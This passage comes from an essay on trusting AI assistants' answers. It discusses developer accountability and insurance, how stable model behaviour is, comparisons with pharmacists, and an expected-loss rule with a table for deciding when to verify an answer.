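The developer is much more stable than its assistant. The same company remains accountable for an error whether it came from a drifting persona, an unlucky sample or a version change. It also doesn't need to predict individual answers to accept responsibility for them. A life insurer can promise to pay claims because it knows roughly how many customers will die this year, even though it doesn't know which ones.

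A developer needs the same kind of estimate. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers and the company pays 50 dollars in compensation for each wrong one. At an error rate of 1%, the company should expect to pay 500,000 dollars. If the rate could be anything from 1% to 5%, the bill could be as high as 2.5 million dollars, and the company doesn't know how much it is promising to pay.

Insurers already cover some AI errors on this basis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Munich Re covers AI models' errors for up to 50 million dollars, and insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely errors are. ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?* reports that Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests models before covering them and may turn down medical diagnostics. An insurer can run these tests and simulations without being able to explain how a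 model works.

Errors that happen together are harder to insure. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, cited in the newsletter article *The coverage gap*, thinks insurers could absorb a $400 or $500 million loss from one company. According to the article, they cannot price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Some insurers have responded by excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains.

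A large developer can pay many claims from its own funds, so a lack of insurance doesn't make it unaccountable. An insurance policy also doesn't prove that an assistant is reliable, since an insurer may cover a poor system if the premium is high enough. Users would learn more from the premium than from the policy's existence, but they are unlikely to know what the premium is.

### Instability as a matter of degree

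The claim that nothing carries over is too strong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes models' beliefs as unstable and far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. Sokol and colleagues talked models out of basic facts. But Smolin and Wilder could predict many of a strong model's decisions from a single estimated degree of belief. These findings are compatible if models are stable in some ways and unstable in others.

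The sceptic's argument also depends on some stability. The sceptic generalises from past conversations in claiming that assistants give way under pressure. Those experiments give the woman reason to expect her own assistant to give way only if assistants have tendencies that last from one conversation to the next, and testers can measure such tendencies.

Researchers could test how far the sceptic is right about drug questions by asking one version of an assistant about 500 pairs of drugs for which the answers are known. They would ask about each pair in a plain question, in a frightened message, at the end of a long conversation and under instructions to be friendly. If the success rates were 95%, 94%, 93% and 95% respectively, the record for plain questions would also support trusting answers in the other conditions, even if many individual answers changed. If the rates were 95%, 80%, 60%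 and 75%, that record would support trusting only answers to plain questions.

The sceptic would be entirely right only if the success rate were useless even for predicting how the same version would do on new plain questions of the same kind. The evidence so far is far from showing that. Rabanser and colleagues' agents lost some accuracy when the tasks were reworded, but kept most of it. There is less evidence about whether success rates hold after an update.

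### What human informants have in addition

The sceptical argument may prove too much, because if trust required a unified mind, people could not trust pharmacists either. Nobody can see inside a pharmacist's head, and people contradict themselves. Queloz and Beckmann mention research by Rozenblit and Keil in which people who were confident they understood a familiar mechanism discovered large gaps when they tried to explain it. The brain also has several routes to the same ability.

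Queloz and Beckmann reply that people are unified enough for practical purposes. A pharmacist who can explain a drug interaction can usually recognise it in a prescription and spot a colleague's mistake about it. People also use pen and paper, and each other, to form a consistent account from what they half remember. Current models coordinate their abilities less reliably, though writing out intermediate steps helps.

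A pharmacist also has a lasting identity. She will remember a serious mistake, and her employer can connect it with her earlier ones. She has a licence and a reputation to lose. She makes familiar kinds of mistakes, such as confusing two drugs with similar names or becoming careless at the end of a long shift, and her colleagues know to watch for them. Few people would think to guard against someone who can explain rhyme but thinks, while writing a poem, that "soft" rhymes with "out".

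A company can supply the lasting identity and have something to lose, but it cannot make its assistant's mistakes familiar, so users and testers have to learn about those from experience. The mistakes can also spread further than a person's. A thousand pharmacists are unlikely to misremember the same pair of drugs on the same day, and National Law Review points out that an employee's bad email reaches one customer while a chatbot's bad answer may reach thousands.

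People have long experience of judging when to rely on a pharmacist, and much less experience of judging when to rely on an assistant. A well-tested assistant might still be right more often than a pharmacist, and a caller to a helpline may never speak to the same pharmacist again.

### Which grounds need one another

A track record can support an answer by itself if it covers the right kind of question, the right conditions and the current version. But users can't produce such a record or keep it up to date, so they depend on a developer that has a reason to do both. Accountability also depends on the record, because a company needs one to know what it is vouching for.

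Inspection can improve a record by showing testers what to test. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a rescue robot that draws a radiation map designed for radiation from solid objects, so the map may mislead a police officer in a contaminated laboratory. Someone who knows how the map works can tell testers to try it there and warn officers about the result. Similarly, if researchers found that an assistant judged drug pairs partly by how often the two names appear together, testers would know to include more pairs that are rarely mentioned together.

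The certifiers that Schmidt and Blatt propose would deserve trust only if the public could scrutinize them, so a user who relied mainly on a test result would still depend on someone's accountability.

### When to check an answer

Whatever grounds she has, a user still needs to decide whether they are good enough. She should check an answer when

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the answer is wrong, L is the average loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking.

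Suppose that a wrong "safe" would put the woman in hospital one time in ten, and that she would count a stay in hospital as a loss of £20,000. L is then £2,000. Calling a pharmacist takes £5 worth of her time. If p is 2%, the expected loss is £40, so she should call. If she asks how long to boil an egg, a wrong answer spoils a 30p egg and looking it up takes 20p worth of time. At the same error rate the expected loss is less than a penny, so she should just boil the egg. (All these costs are invented.)

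She could also skip the second medicine. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns AI agents acting on stored information, includes this option in its calculation. Suppose she values avoiding the discomfort of going without the medicine at K = £50. If she would otherwise take it, a perfect check is worth p(L − K), because finding an error still leaves her without the medicine. When p is 2%, that is £39. Once p is above K/L, or 2.5%, skipping the medicine is better than taking it unchecked. A check is then worth (1 − p)K, because it may show that she can take the medicine. When p is 10%, that is £45, so she should still call. But if K were only £3, she should skip both the medicine and the call.

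A check is useless if it can't change the decision. Suppose her assistant is right 80% of the time, and agreement from a second assistant would raise this to 89%. The remaining 11% chance of error still means an expected loss of £220, so she should not take the medicine just because the two assistants agree.

But she doesn't know p. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, a review, reports that models did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training. Ceylan and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5 was 65.5% accurate on interactions, but they measured how often it agreed with a drug database about whether a patient's interactions were "major" or "contraindicated", not how often it noticed them. Of the 726 interactions it reported, the database rated only 80 that serious, so by the database's standards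 it gave far too many warnings. In *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability*, GPT-5 made no factual errors in 20 answers about high blood pressure in pregnancy, but 20 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of 14%.

She can avoid estimating p by calculating c/L, the error rate above which a check is worth making. The last column of this table shows how many randomly chosen test questions the assistant would have to answer without a mistake to show, at 95% confidence, that its error rate is below c/L.

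| Question | Loss if wrong | Cost of check | Break-even error rate | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two medicines safe together? | £2,000 | £5 | 0.25% | About 1,200 |
| Is the museum open on Monday? | £20 | 50p | 2.5% | About 120 |
| How long should I boil an egg? | 30p | 20p | 67% | 3 |

She can skip the check for the egg without knowing p, since few assistants are wrong about eggs two times in three. For the medicines, she should call unless somebody has shown her an exceptionally good record on similar pairs. Not knowing p matters most for the museum, where a plausible error rate could be above or below the threshold for checking.

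Being fairly confident in the assistant isn't enough when the potential loss is large. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that its error rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is 0.59%, which gives an expected loss of £11.80, so she should still call. Most of that expected loss comes from the unlikely case in which the error rate is 5%.

Near the break-even point, a small change can reverse the right decision. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds that slight differences in a worker's or a system's ability can abruptly change whether the worker should do a task alone, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. An update that raised the error rate on opening hours from 2% to 3% would make checking worthwhile, but the user would probably not notice the change.

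In a task with many steps, the timing of checks also matters, because an early error can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a method for choosing when an AI agent should ask its user for confirmation. Among 48 people supervising agents, checking at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% preferred it.

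To measure whether people check sensibly, *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, recommends recording how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A lawyer who accepts everything scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second.
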